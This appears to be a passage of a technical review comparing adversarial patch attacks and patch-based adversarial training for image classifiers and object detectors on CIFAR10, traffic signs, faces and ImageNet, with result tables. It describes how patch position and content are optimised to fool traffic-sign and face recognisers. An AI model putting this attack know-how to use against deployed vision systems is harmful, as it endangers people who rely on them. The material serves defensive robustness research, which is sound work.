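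Rao and colleagues also tested the robust sparse Fourier transform, a defense that processes the image instead of changing the training. It keeps the few strongest frequency components of an image and treats the rest as possible tampering. It failed against AP-FullLO, with errors of 96.7% when applied to the whole image and 90.6% when applied block by block. It also raised the error on clean images from the normal model's 9.7% to 12.8% and 11.1%, respectively.

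### Traffic signs, where position matters most

The same models trained on GTSRB gave these robust test errors in percent:

| Model | AP-Fixed (fixed position) | AP-Rand (random position) | AP-RandLO (one-direction search) | AP-FullLO (four-direction search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12.5 | 95.4 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| Occlusion | 6.7 | 69.2 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| AT-Fixed | 3.0 | 85.6 | 92.3 | 93.9 |
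| AT-Rand | 3.4 | 11.3 | 15.6 | 16.4 |
| AT-RandLO | 3.1 | 7.6 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| AT-FullLO | 3.3 | 7.4 | 10.6 | 10.6 |

The normal model has 95.4% error with patches at random positions but 12.5% error with a patch in row 3 and column 3. Testing only that position would make the model seem quite resistant to patches.

Trying many positions could explain much of this result, even if the fixed position is not unusually harmless. Under AP-Rand, each of the 33 restarts also draws a new position, so the attacker tries about 31 different places per image and counts the worst. The normal model gets 2.7% of the signs wrong without any patch, so a patch at the fixed position fools it on about a tenth of them. If patches at 31 places each fooled it on a tenth of the signs, independently of each other, it would classify only $0.9^{31}\approx 4\%$ of the signs correctly under all of them, which is close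 to the result under AP-Rand. This calculation is too generous to the attacker, because some signs are easier to attack than others wherever the patch lies, and each random place gets one run instead of 33. But many places are probably more dangerous than a spot near the corner, where a round sign leaves mostly background. Whichever explanation matters more, a test at one position is weak evidence of the model's robustness.

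On traffic signs, AT-Fixed has an error of 3.0% when the patch is at the position it was trained on, but 85.6% when the patch can appear elsewhere. That is worse than the occlusion model, which saw patches everywhere in training but never a properly optimized one. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that position might affect robustness more than content does. The traffic sign results fit that reading, but the order is reversed on CIFAR10, where AT-Fixed has an error of 85.1% under AP-FullLO and the occlusion model 99.9%. Neither model is robust on either data set, so the comparison mainly shows that a defender needs both varied positions and optimized content.

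Training with patches at one place protects poorly against patches elsewhere, so models trained without patches in the forbidden center of the image may be weak there too. Patches at the allowed positions come close to the center on all sides, which probably helps. But Rao and colleagues didn't test any model with a patch in the center, so the 10.6% and 45.1% hold only for an attacker who also avoids it.

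On GTSRB, searching for the patch's position during training lowers the error under attack from 16.4% with random positions (AT-Rand) to 10.4% with AT-RandLO and 10.6% with AT-FullLO, a gain of about 75 signs out of 1,273. Unlike on CIFAR10, AT-RandLO does as well as AT-FullLO, though its search takes less compute. Rao and colleagues suggest that this is because traffic signs are harder to attack, which leaves less room for improvement. The best models misclassify 2.4% to 2.7% of the signs even without a patch, and the attack raises their error by only about 8 percentage points.

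### Accuracy without an attack

Adversarial training against small changes over the whole image usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. The clean test error in this experiment, in percent and on the full test sets, shows nothing of the kind:

| Data set | Normal | Occlusion | AT-Fixed | AT-Rand | AT-RandLO | AT-FullLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 9.7 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
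| GTSRB | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

On CIFAR10, AT-FullLO misclassifies about 90 fewer of the 10,000 test images than the normal model. Rao and colleagues suspect that patched images are so different from clean ones that learning to classify them doesn't interfere with classifying clean images, and that the patches may keep the network from relying too heavily on details of the training set. The occlusion model supports the second idea because it gets most of the same improvement from patches with random content. The benefit therefore looks like the usual effect of training on more varied images and has little to do with robustness. The improvement may well be smaller on a larger network that is already more accurate.

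The result also differs from that of Wu and colleagues, whose training made the clean error on traffic signs nearly six times as high. Several differences between the experiments could matter. Wu and colleagues only fine-tuned a finished network, and ROA can put its rectangle on the middle of the sign, where Rao and colleagues never put theirs. Rao and colleagues also trained from scratch for 200 passes with 50 clean images in each batch, which probably helped. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so the cautious reading is that patch training sometimes raises the clean error, but on small images it can avoid doing so if the patches stay away from the center.

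### Maps of the vulnerable positions

To see where the networks are weak, Rao and colleagues ran AP-FullLO with 1,000 restarts and 10 steps per run. They drew one heatmap of all the final patch positions and another of only those where the patch changed the label. The patch could cause an error from nearly every allowed position against the normal and occlusion models, but only from a few specific positions against the adversarially trained models, where many of the final positions caused no error. In their example for AT-FullLO, none of the 1,000 restarts succeeded.

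Rao and colleagues conclude that adversarial training shrinks the vulnerable part of the image. The more careful wording on the project page, that the maps suggest this, seems about right, because ten steps make a weak attack. At the test step size of 0.05, a pixel that starts at mid-grey can only just reach black or white, and the patch can move at most 20 pixels. The trained models' errors rise steeply when the attack gets hundreds of steps, so a longer attack would presumably fill in some of the empty areas in the heatmaps. The maps do show that these models have *easy* targets in fewer places.

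Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, found a similar pattern on faces. They tried a sticker with fixed content at every point of a grid on 100 photographs. The positions that fooled the network formed clusters, which largely overlapped between four face classifiers trained with different loss functions. Clusters help an attack that moves the patch 2 pixels at a time, because a patch that reaches the edge of a vulnerable region can then move further in. They are less convenient for a defender who trains on one position per image at each step, since an image may have several vulnerable regions and each run of the attack ends in only one. Wei and colleagues therefore train a network that predicts a distribution of vulnerable positions for each face, as a mixture of five Gaussians, and draw the training positions from it. An extra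 loss term keeps the distribution from collapsing to a single point. Because the sticker's content never changes, their results can't show how the regions shift when the content adapts to the position.

For larger images, Kimhi and colleagues built maps by pasting ten ready-made universal patches, in three sizes, every 2 pixels on ImageNet photographs. For one of the patches at 50×50 pixels, 94% of the correctly classified images had at least one position where the patch changed the label of a standard ResNet-50. At 10×10 pixels, 0.2% of the image, the share was still 71%. Testing every image, patch, size and position would take about 19 billion runs of the network, but Kimhi and colleagues report 110 million. They attribute the gap to placements that stick out of the frame, which can explain only a small part of it. The maps must therefore cover only a fraction of the combinations, and the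 percentages are best taken as rough. The results still agree with Rao and colleagues' maps of the undefended network, which showed that a patch could succeed almost anywhere.

### Universal patches and other tasks

Rao and colleagues also tested the models against universal patches, which they computed on the last 1,000 test images of CIFAR10. Each patch had a random position that was the same for all images. With the first of the ten classes as the target, the robust test error was 74.8% for the normal model and 9.1% for AT-FullLO. AT-FullLO misclassifies 8.8% of the test images without any patch, so the universal patch had almost no effect on it.

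The same model fails on 45.1% of the images under image-specific patches, and such a large gap is unsurprising. The check is also weak because the attacker didn't search for the position. A fairer test of a model trained on moving patches would optimize the universal patch's position along with its content.

It is less clear whether the method carries over to other tasks. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, credit it with reducing the vulnerable regions but consider it impractical for object detectors, which have to find and label every object in a scene, because the possible patch positions depend on where the objects are and there are too many combinations to compute a new patch at every training step. Optimizing one universal patch against the detector YOLOv5 in the usual way took them 49 hours on a single graphics card. Their faster method made 25 patches in 113 hours, but with a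 lower average success rate (60% instead of 67%). They train the detector on these premade patches instead of attacking the current model at each step.

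## Position search against more pixel steps at equal compute

With four-direction search in training, AT-FullLO's error on CIFAR10 was 18 points lower than AT-Rand's, but the search took five times as many forward passes. Training could instead leave the patch where it started and use those passes for more pixel steps. Rao and colleagues compared the two approaches by giving every training attack the same 50 forward passes per image. Random positions with more pixel steps did clearly better on CIFAR10, while position search did better on the traffic signs.

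### What 50 forward passes pay for

A pixel step takes one forward and one backward pass, and each direction that the attack tests adds another forward pass. Fifty forward passes therefore allow 50 pixel steps at a fixed or random position, 25 steps with one-direction search (50/2), or 10 steps with four-direction search (50/5). The standard AT-RandLO model already used 25 steps, so the comparison uses it unchanged. The standard AT-FullLO model also used 25 steps, which took 125 forward passes.

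The table sorts these models and the other standard ones by total passes per attacked image, counting forward and backward passes equally. The last two columns give robust test error in percent under AP-FullLO with all 33 attack runs.

| Position in training | Pixel steps | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total passes | CIFAR10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 85.1 | 93.9 |
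| Random | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 63.3 | 16.4 |
| Four-direction search | 10 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 56.5 | 23.2 |
| One-direction search | 25 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 62.8 | 10.4 |
| Fixed | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 76.9 | 91.6 |
| Random | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 35.7 | 20.0 |
| Four-direction search | 25 | 125 | 25 | 150 | 45.1 | 10.6 |

On CIFAR10, the model trained at random positions with 50 steps has by far the lowest error. It beats even the standard AT-FullLO model, whose training attack used 2.5 times as many forward passes. Starting from random positions and 25 steps, adding 25 pixel steps took 50 more passes and cut the error by 27.6 points, while adding four-direction search took 100 more and cut it by 18.2 points. Rao and colleagues conclude that training at random positions could be the better choice when compute is limited. They also expect improved search methods to outperform their own greedy one,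 which takes whichever short move looks best at the moment.

They don't report clean error for the retrained models, so the extra steps might have reduced accuracy on ordinary images. The reduction can't be large, though, because robust test error includes the images that a model gets wrong without a patch. The 50-step random model's robust error is only 13.2% when the patch stays in row 3 and column 3, so its clean error on those 1,000 images is at most 13.2%. The 25-step version's clean error is 9.1% on the full test set.

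On the traffic signs, doubling the pixel steps to 50 at random positions raised the error from 16.4% to 20.0%. One-direction search with 25 steps had an error of 10.4%, or about 120 fewer failures among the 1,273 signs than the 50-step random model. Four-direction search did equally well with 25 steps but had an error of 23.2% with 10. Ten training steps are just enough to take a pixel from black to white once, so the search probably moved poorly optimized patches around.

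The two data sets disagree, perhaps because 25 steps already produce strong patches against traffic signs, so that more steps add little and the patch's position decides whether the attack succeeds. Photographs of animals and vehicles vary more, and the network may need to see better-optimized patches before their position matters much. This explanation would fit the numbers, but nobody has tested it.

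### The backward passes

Comparing the attacks at equal forward passes favors random positions, because testing a move needs no backward pass. With 50 forward passes each, the attack with random positions also ran 50 backward passes, one-direction search ran 25, and four-direction search ran 10. The totals were therefore 100, 75 and 60 passes. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, these totals are equivalent to 150, 100 and 70 forward passes.

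If each method had 100 total passes, one-direction search could use 33 pixel steps and four-direction search 16. Four-direction search would probably still do poorly on CIFAR10. Its error was 56.5% with 10 steps and 45.1% with 25, so 16 steps should give an error between those, well above 35.7%. The result for one-direction search is harder to guess, since the error at random positions fell so steeply between 25 and 50 steps. On the traffic signs, counting all passes strengthens the case for position search, because one-direction search won with three quarters of the computation.

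The attack's passes through the network account for almost all of the compute used in training. Over 200 epochs on the 50,000 CIFAR10 training images, with a patch on half of them, the developer attacks 5 million images. At 100 passes each, the attacks take 500 million passes, compared with about 20 million for updating the weights.

### The runs that are missing

The comparison does not include position search with 50 pixel steps, which would take 150 total passes for one-direction search and 300 for four-direction search. Those two models would show whether moving the patch still helps once its pixels are well optimized, which matters to developers with plenty of compute. The comparison also lacks models trained at random positions with 75 steps, which would match the standard AT-FullLO model in total passes, or with 125 steps, which would match it in forward passes. Without them, it is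 unclear whether the error keeps falling after 50 steps or has already leveled off.

As in the main experiment, Rao and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars, so the 21-point difference on CIFAR10 between the 50-step random model and the four-direction model with the same forward passes rests on one trained model of each kind. The fixed-position model also improved with 50 steps, from 85.1% to 76.9%, which is at least consistent with that difference. On the traffic signs, a model trained with twice as many pixel steps was less robust for no obvious reason, which hints at how much training runs can vary. Still, the advantage of search on the signs is probably real, because the two models trained with search and 25 steps have errors of 10.4% and 10.6%, while the two trained at random positions have 16.4% and 20.0%.

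### How the ranking depends on the test attack

All these errors come from a very heavy test. Against each image, AP-FullLO runs 6,000 pixel steps in total, which takes 30,000 forward passes. Rao and colleagues also tested the standard models with only 50 steps and three restarts, which takes 750 forward passes for the same attack. On CIFAR10 the lighter test gave these robust test errors in percent:

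| Test attack | Normal | Occlusion | AT-Fixed | AT-Rand | AT-RandLO | AT-FullLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-Fixed | 99.0 | 77.3 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 12.7 | 11.1 |
| AP-Rand | 99.7 | 86.6 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 18.4 | 14.2 |
| AP-RandLO | 99.7 | 87.4 | 45.5 | 26.3 | 24.3 | 22.0 |
| AP-FullLO | 99.6 | 88.9 | 48.4 | 25.7 | 26.0 | 24.4 |

Under the light AP-FullLO attack, AT-Rand and AT-FullLO differ by 13 images out of 1,000, which is well within chance. Under the full-strength attack, they differ by 182. A developer using only the light test would have concluded that four-direction search tripled the training attack's compute without any benefit.

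The number of steps matters most. Besides AT-Rand, whose error climbed so steeply under longer AP-Rand attacks, Rao and colleagues put three other models through the same test. The errors on CIFAR10, again in percent, were:

| Steps | Restarts | Normal | Occlusion | AT-Fixed | AT-Rand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 96.9 | 54.7 | 31.2 | 16.4 |
| 25 | 3 | 98.9 | 76.1 | 33.7 | 16.7 |
| 50 | 3 | 99.7 | 86.6 | 35.3 | 16.8 |
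| 100 | 3 | 99.8 | 93.8 | 43.3 | 18.1 |
| 500 | 3 | 99.9 | 95.1 | 63.8 | 37.9 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 73.9 | 57.2 |
| 100 | 30 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 71.2 | 33.0 |

AT-Rand was trained on 25-step patches, and its error barely changes under attacks of up to 100 steps but rises sharply under longer ones. Like AT-Fixed, it seems to have learned to resist mainly the patches that a short attack finds.

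The equal-compute result may depend on the length of the test attack. The longest test attacks have 1,000 steps, which is 40 times as many as the 25 used to train most of the models, but only 20 times as many as the 50 used to train the model with random positions. If training with more steps mainly raises the number of steps needed to break a model, a 5,000-step attack could shrink the 50-step model's lead. That model leads against the attacks that Rao and colleagues used, but nobody has run a 5,000-step attack, so the size of its lead against longer attacks is unknown.

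The two largest tests in the table use the same compute, since 1,000 steps with three restarts and 100 steps with 30 restarts both come to 3,000 steps. The long runs optimize the pixels for longer, while the short runs try more positions. Against AT-Rand, the model trained at random positions, the long runs reach 57.2% and the short runs 33.0%. Against AT-Fixed the two are within three points of each other, and against the occlusion model the short runs do slightly better. On CIFAR10, then, AT-Rand is more vulnerable to longer pixel optimization than to a wider position search.

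### Cheaper ways to choose a position

Trial moves use a lot of compute to find a good position because each forward pass gives the loss at only one position. A backward pass gives a gradient for every pixel, and these gradients can be used to score every position with almost no extra compute. Wu and colleagues' gradient-based search for ROA does this once, before the pixel steps begin.

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) searches for a new position at every step. The attack keeps a score for each position where the patch fits, and a full-size array of pending pixel changes. Only the changes under the patch take effect. After each forward and backward pass, the attack multiplies every pixel's gradient by its pending change to estimate how much the loss would change if the patch covered that pixel. For example, a gradient of 0.6 and a pending change of −0.5 give −0.3, an estimated drop in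 the loss. The attack adds up these products over the window of each position, adjusts the scores accordingly and puts the patch where the score is highest. It also uses the same gradient to update the pixels. The patch can cross the whole image in one step, whereas Rao and colleagues' patch moves 2 pixels. If the position stays the same for a set number of steps, the attack resets the scores at random.

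Zhong and Liu train with 20 steps, or 40 passes per attacked image, which is fewer than for any model in the equal-compute table. On CIFAR10 with 5×5 patches, the trained network had 55.9% robust accuracy under their strongest combination of attacks, compared with 1.7% for an undefended network. On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the trained network had 39.6% robust accuracy with 14×14 patches. The CIFAR10 errors in the two papers aren't comparable because the 5×5 patch has less than half the area of Rao and colleagues' 8×8 patch.

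These results don't isolate the effect of position either. Zhong and Liu compare their patch-trained network with an undefended one and with one trained on scattered pixel changes, but not with one trained for 20 steps on patches at random positions. Training that network would have taken the same compute, so the comparison would have shown whether position search helps more than extra pixel steps. No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the equal-compute test on classifiers.

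Their experiments cast doubt on the attack that produced all the errors above. Zhong and Liu ran Rao and colleagues' attack, under the name LOAP, against their own patch-trained networks and compared it with the most damaging version of Sparse-PGD. Robust accuracy was 73.1% under LOAP and 56.0% under Sparse-PGD on CIFAR10, and 73.0% and 41.2% on ImageNet-100. Sparse-PGD found far more errors even though the networks had trained on it, which should have made them more resistant to it than to LOAP. A stronger attack might therefore rank Rao and colleagues' models differently again.

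### Gradient guidance and gradient reuse in object detectors

The cost of trial moves is worse for object detectors, because every object in the image needs its own patch. In the accounting of Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, Rao and colleagues' search takes

$$n\times k\times(1+t)$$

passes for $n$ objects, $k$ pixel steps and $t$ trial moves per step. One object, 25 steps and four moves give 125, the forward-pass count from before. An image with ten objects needs 1,250.

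Li and colleagues avoid the trial moves. They put a square at a random place near the middle of each object's bounding box (the rectangle that the detector should draw around the object) and divide it into 64 tiles. They average the size of the gradient within each tile and keep the half with the largest averages. Only those tiles change, by at most 64 of the 255 brightness levels, so the patch is a scatter of small tiles rather than one solid square. The whole image also gets a faint adversarial change of at most 4 levels.

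To test how much the gradient contributed, they trained another detector on tiles chosen at random, which takes the same number of passes. They measured average precision, a score up to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalizes false detections. Under AdvPatch, an attack that uses a patch to hide people from detectors, the detector trained on random tiles scored 59.0 and the one trained on gradient-chosen tiles scored 77.6.

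The 18.6-point difference overstates the benefit of choosing places by gradient, because most of it comes from the damage done by breaking the square into random tiles. A detector trained on plain, undivided squares scored 72.8, so the gain over the ordinary patch is 4.8 points. That gain also depends on keeping half of the tiles, since keeping 30% or 70% gave 51.3 and 63.0, both lower than the plain square. Gradient-chosen tiles helped much more against clothing printed with adversarial patterns, where the score against one attack rose from 24.9 to 63.3. Li and colleagues give that last figure as 60.2 elsewhere for what appears to be the same model, so a difference of a few points may not mean much.

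Li and colleagues also save compute by reusing gradients. Ordinary adversarial training runs a backward pass for each pixel step, uses the gradient for the image and discards the gradient for the weights. Li and colleagues use both, updating the weights and the patch together. They repeat this eight times on each batch and go through the training set correspondingly fewer times, so the number of passes stays close to that of ordinary training. Some of this saving is lost in practice. *PBCAT* reports that training the detector Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 34 hours for a similar method without patches. For two other detectors the increase was 46% and 50%. Li and colleagues attribute most of the increase to choosing the patch locations on the CPU, and expect a GPU version to be faster.

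If positions can be scored from the gradient with almost no extra compute, a classifier could be trained on patches that move at each of 50 pixel steps, using the same 100 passes as training at random positions. That would be the fairest test yet of whether position search helps on CIFAR10, and the network is small enough to repeat the run several times.

Gradient reuse is riskier because each patch gets only a handful of updates before the next batch, and the CIFAR10 results suggest that training needs well-optimized patches. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) studies a related setting, in which the attacker changes scattered pixels instead of a patch. There, much shorter training attacks cut robust accuracy from 36.2% to 0.0% with plain adversarial training, and from 61.7% to 31.0% with the TRADES variant. One cause is catastrophic overfitting,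 in which a network learns to resist the weak attack it trains on but remains vulnerable to stronger ones.

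## A trained generator that chooses position and content, and the ImageNet results

Almost every attack described so far optimizes its patch from scratch for each image, so training has to repeat that optimization each time an image comes up. Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (GDPA), instead trained a second neural network, the generator, which takes an image and returns a position and the patch's pixels in one forward pass. They trained classifiers against this attack on faces, traffic signs and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Nobody else seems to have published a classifier for all 1,000 classes that was trained on patches at optimized positions.

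### One network for the position and the pixels

The generator consists of an encoder $G_E$, which turns the image $x$ into a list of features, and two heads that both work from those features. The position head $G_L$ gives two coordinates, and the pixel head $G_P$ gives the patch's content $q$:

$$(l_x,l_y)=\tanh\big(G_L(G_E(x))/\beta\big),\qquad q=0.5\,\tanh\big(G_P(G_E(x))\big)+0.5.$$

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so the coordinates stay in that range, with (0, 0) at the center of the image, and the pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Each head is a single layer, so the encoder does nearly all of the computation.

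The attack works well only with a suitable value of the constant $\beta$. If the position head outputs 300 and $\beta=100$, the coordinate is $\tanh(3)\approx 0.995$, which is practically at the edge of the image. The tanh curve is almost flat there, so there is hardly any gradient to move the patch away. With $\beta=3000$ the coordinate is $\tanh(0.1)\approx 0.1$, and the patch can still move freely. On faces, with patches covering 5% of the image, the attack succeeded 15.6% of the time at $\beta=100$, 20.8% at 500 and 88.4% at 3,000. Li and Ji then used 3,000 everywhere.

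### How the gradient reaches the position

Earlier attacks search for a position by trial, because gradient steps on the mask don't work. GDPA avoids this problem by sliding the whole patch. It starts with a mask and a content array, each with the patch in the center, and moves both by the distance the coordinates specify. That distance is rarely a whole number of pixels, so GDPA uses bilinear interpolation, which sets each pixel of the moved array to a weighted average of the nearest pixels in the old one.

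A single row of pixels is enough to show it. Take six image pixels with the value 0.2 and a two-pixel patch with the values 1.0 and 0.6 in the third and fourth places. Sliding the patch a quarter of a pixel to the right gives:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Content | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Patched row | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.2 |

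The third pixel, for instance, is $0.25\cdot 0.2+0.75\cdot 0.75\approx 0.61$. As the patch slides further right, the third pixel falls at a rate of 1.3 per pixel of movement, while the fourth rises at 0.4 and the fifth at 0.1. Suppose the gradients of the loss at these three pixels are −0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The loss then rises at a rate of $0.65+0.04+0.04=0.73$ per pixel of movement, so moving right helps the attacker. Backpropagation passes this gradient to the position head.

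Like any gradient, this one describes only small movements, so it can't reveal a much weaker spot on the other side of the picture. Training the generator on many images partly makes up for this, because what it learns from one face can help with the next. On faces, the trained generator placed its patches near the eyes, nose and mouth, and the patches resembled facial features.

Li and Ji also tried a generator that outputs a full-size content array instead of a small patch that the program then moves into place. With patches covering 1% of the image, the success rate dropped from 46.3% to 24.9% on faces and from 96.3% to 63.8% on ImageNet. They suspect that the larger output is harder to optimize.

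Once trained, the generator attacked the 470 test faces in 2.76 seconds, while 50 steps of PGD took 108 seconds. ROA took 129 seconds with the gradient-based position search and 249 with the exhaustive one. These times exclude the generator's training, which takes 30 passes over the training images. The exhaustive search adds only about 140 seconds to PGD's time, far less than its number of network passes suggests, probably because a graphics card can process many grey test images at once, whereas PGD steps must run in sequence.

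### ROA's two stages against a joint choice

Li and Ji make two objections to ROA: it is slow, and a position chosen with a grey rectangle may not be the best one for the finished patch. Their own attack results allow a test of the second objection. They attacked undefended classifiers with LaVAN (Karmon and colleagues' attack, which doesn't search for a position), both versions of ROA, and GDPA. The success rates of the untargeted attacks, in percent, by the share of the image that the patch covers, were:

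| Data set | Attack | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | LaVAN | 33.4 | 58.7 | 85.1 | 93.9 |
| | ROA, gradient-based search | 36.2 | 61.8 | 87.3 | 93.6 |
| | ROA, exhaustive search | 37.1 | 63.0 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| | GDPA | 39.6 | 64.1 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
| Faces | LaVAN | 31.9 | 42.7 | 56.3 | 92.0 |
| | ROA, gradient-based search | 37.5 | 62.3 | 84.2 | 99.6 |
| | ROA, exhaustive search | 38.3 | 64.5 | 86.0 | 99.6 |
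| | GDPA | 46.3 | 76.4 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet | LaVAN | 89.2 | 92.8 | 97.8 | 99.9 |
| | ROA, gradient-based search | 93.5 | 94.6 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| | ROA, exhaustive search | 94.8 | 95.3 | 99.2 | 99.7 |
| | GDPA | 96.3 | 96.9 | 99.7 | 99.8 |

On faces, GDPA beats exhaustive ROA by 8 points with 1% patches and by 12 with 2% patches. In every other setting the lead is below 3 points, and with 10% patches it is negligible. Searching with a grey rectangle thus seems to find a good enough position most of the time, and to miss mainly when the patch is small compared with the features it must land on.

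Even GDPA's lead on faces may not come from position, because GDPA also generates its pixels differently. The other attacks ran for only 50 steps of size 4, and a pixel may need to change by up to 255 levels. If 50 steps left their patches not fully optimized, GDPA would have won even with the same positions.

Targeted attacks, where hiding part of the image isn't enough, support the objection better. With 1% patches on ImageNet, exhaustive ROA reached the attacker's label 81.1% of the time, compared with 86.3% for LaVAN and 89.3% for GDPA. LaVAN also beat ROA on traffic signs at every patch size except 10%. So on ImageNet and traffic signs, ROA's position search was no better than having none, although ROA beat LaVAN on faces. This weakness matters less for defense than for attack because DOA trains on untargeted patches.

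GDPA has been a much weaker attack in other researchers' tests. In *DIFFender*, Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) ran it on four ImageNet classifiers, using 512 images that the classifiers labeled correctly without a patch. Accuracy under GDPA was 64.8% for Inception-V3, 73.8% for ResNet-50, 76.2% for ViT-B/16 and 78.1% for Swin-S, while accuracy under LaVAN was between 2.0% and 14.8%. In *DiffPAD*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap on two newer networks. GDPA lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy from 83.9% to 77.1% and Swin-V2's from 83.4% to 75.7%, whereas LaVAN lowered them to 3.9% and 0%.

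These results are hard to reconcile with success rates above 96%. One likely reason is that Li and Ji attacked VGG19, an older network, on ImageNet, and Fu and colleagues mention GDPA's high success rate on the VGG family. Another likely reason is that Fu and colleagues used the default settings, and a badly chosen $\beta$ is enough to put every patch in a corner. Either way, a developer who trains a modern classifier against an untuned generator may be training it on almost harmless patches.

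### Training the classifier against the generator

GDPA training replaces the patch in the usual objective with the generator that makes it:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f(\tilde{x}_G;\,w),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $\tilde{x}_G$ is the image with the patch that $G$ produces for it. The developer starts with a finished classifier and a generator already trained to attack it. Then the two take turns. The generator's weights change so as to raise the loss, and the classifier's weights change so as to lower it.

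The patches were 70×70 pixels on faces and ImageNet, about 10% of a 224×224 image, and 7×7 pixels on the 32×32 traffic signs. Training ran for 1,000 epochs on faces, 5,000 on signs and 100 on ImageNet.

Training for that long cancels much of the speed advantage. For each image in each epoch, updating the generator takes a forward and a backward pass through the classifier, and updating the classifier takes two more. That adds up to about 4,000 classifier passes per face over the whole run, not counting passes through the generator. Wu and colleagues needed only five epochs for DOA. With the gradient-based search and 50 pixel steps, DOA takes about 134 classifier passes per image in each epoch, or 670 in total. Li and Ji may have trained for much longer than necessary, but nothing in their results indicates that GDPA training needs less compute overall.

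The classifier may also learn to resist only this particular generator. Rao and colleagues' networks withstood attacks as long as those used in training but failed against longer ones. Training against a generator that improves a little at each turn could leave a similar weakness.

### Faces and traffic signs

Li and Ji used the same ten identities and 40 stop signs as Wu and colleagues. The accuracies below, in percent, are for 300 attack steps with the eyeglass frames and 1,000 with the stickers, the longest attacks they ran:

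| Training | Faces, no attack | Faces, eyeglasses | Signs, no attack | Signs, stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 24.3 |
| PGD on the whole image | 97.3 | 36.6 | 97.5 | 42.5 |
| DOA, gradient-based search | 99.2 | 81.9 | 95.6 | 82.8 |
| DOA, exhaustive search | 99.0 | 85.9 | 92.9 | 90.8 |
| GDPA | 99.6 | 94.9 | 98.5 | 94.6 |

The DOA results on signs are close to the 84% and 90.5% that Wu and colleagues measured, so Li and Ji's comparison seems fair to DOA. Under attack, the GDPA-trained network correctly classified about 42 more of the 470 faces than the better DOA network. Its lead of 3.8 points on the stop signs amounts to one or two signs out of 40. The difference on signs is more notable without an attack. GDPA training reached 98.5% accuracy on the full validation set, against 92.9% for DOA, and avoided nearly all of the accuracy loss that DOA caused.

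The eyeglasses and stickers both have fixed places. For faces, Li and Ji also ran the attacks that choose a position, with patches covering 10% of the image:

| Training | Accuracy under ROA | Accuracy under GDPA |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the whole image | 32.8 | 30.5 |
| DOA | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| GDPA | 90.4 | 88.2 |

DOA holds up well, losing about 11 points to an attacker who looks for its weak spot. GDPA training's lead also shrinks to between 1 and 2.5 points, or about six to eleven faces. If training on jointly chosen positions were much better than training on the positions ROA chooses, its advantage should have been largest here.

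Wei and colleagues provide an independent check on two face recognition networks. Their test included a network trained on patches at random positions, which Li and Ji left out. Three of the four attacks paste a sticker with fixed content and search only for its place. RHDE searches by repeated queries. DOP-LOA starts from the places that a trained network predicts to be dangerous, and DOP-DTA adapts that whole prediction to the network under attack. The fourth attack is GDPA. The table gives attack success rates in percent, so lower is better:

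| Network | Attack | Normal | Random positions | GDPA training | Wei and colleagues' training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | RHDE | 42.2 | 21.2 | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| | GDPA | 53.0 | 19.9 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| | DOP-LOA | 84.3 | 59.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| | DOP-DTA | 83.0 | 31.4 | 15.4 | 6.0 |
| ArcFace | RHDE | 43.7 | 12.8 | 18.8 | 7.8 |
| | GDPA | 25.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| | DOP-LOA | 36.7 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
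| | DOP-DTA | 53.2 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

On FaceNet, training with learned patch positions protects clearly better than training with random ones. On ArcFace, training with random positions already gives most of the protection, and it protects better against RHDE than GDPA training does. Rao and colleagues similarly found that the benefit of position search differed between their two data sets.

The GDPA-trained face network also resisted PGD over the whole image, a result that is harder to believe. At a limit of 16 brightness levels per pixel, it kept 94.5% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for the network trained on exactly that attack and 0% for both DOA networks. Li and Ji suggest that training on patches in many places adds up to something like training on a whole-image attack, but DOA's rectangles also move around the image, and DOA gained nothing. The cause may instead be gradient masking,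 in which training makes the gradients uninformative, so that gradient attacks fail even though the network still has weak spots. The test attack was also crude. Its steps were 20 levels long, more than the largest change it allowed, so the pixels could only jump around near their limits. An attack with smaller steps, or one that uses no gradients, would show whether the network is really robust.

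### ImageNet under LaVAN patches

On ImageNet, Li and Ji tested their classifiers with LaVAN patches of three sizes. The accuracies in percent were:

| Training | No attack | 1% patch | 2% patch | 5% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76.6 | 41.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| PGD on the whole image | 62.4 | 45.4 | 37.8 | 12.0 |
| DOA, gradient-based search | 61.9 | 52.8 | 51.1 | 47.3 |
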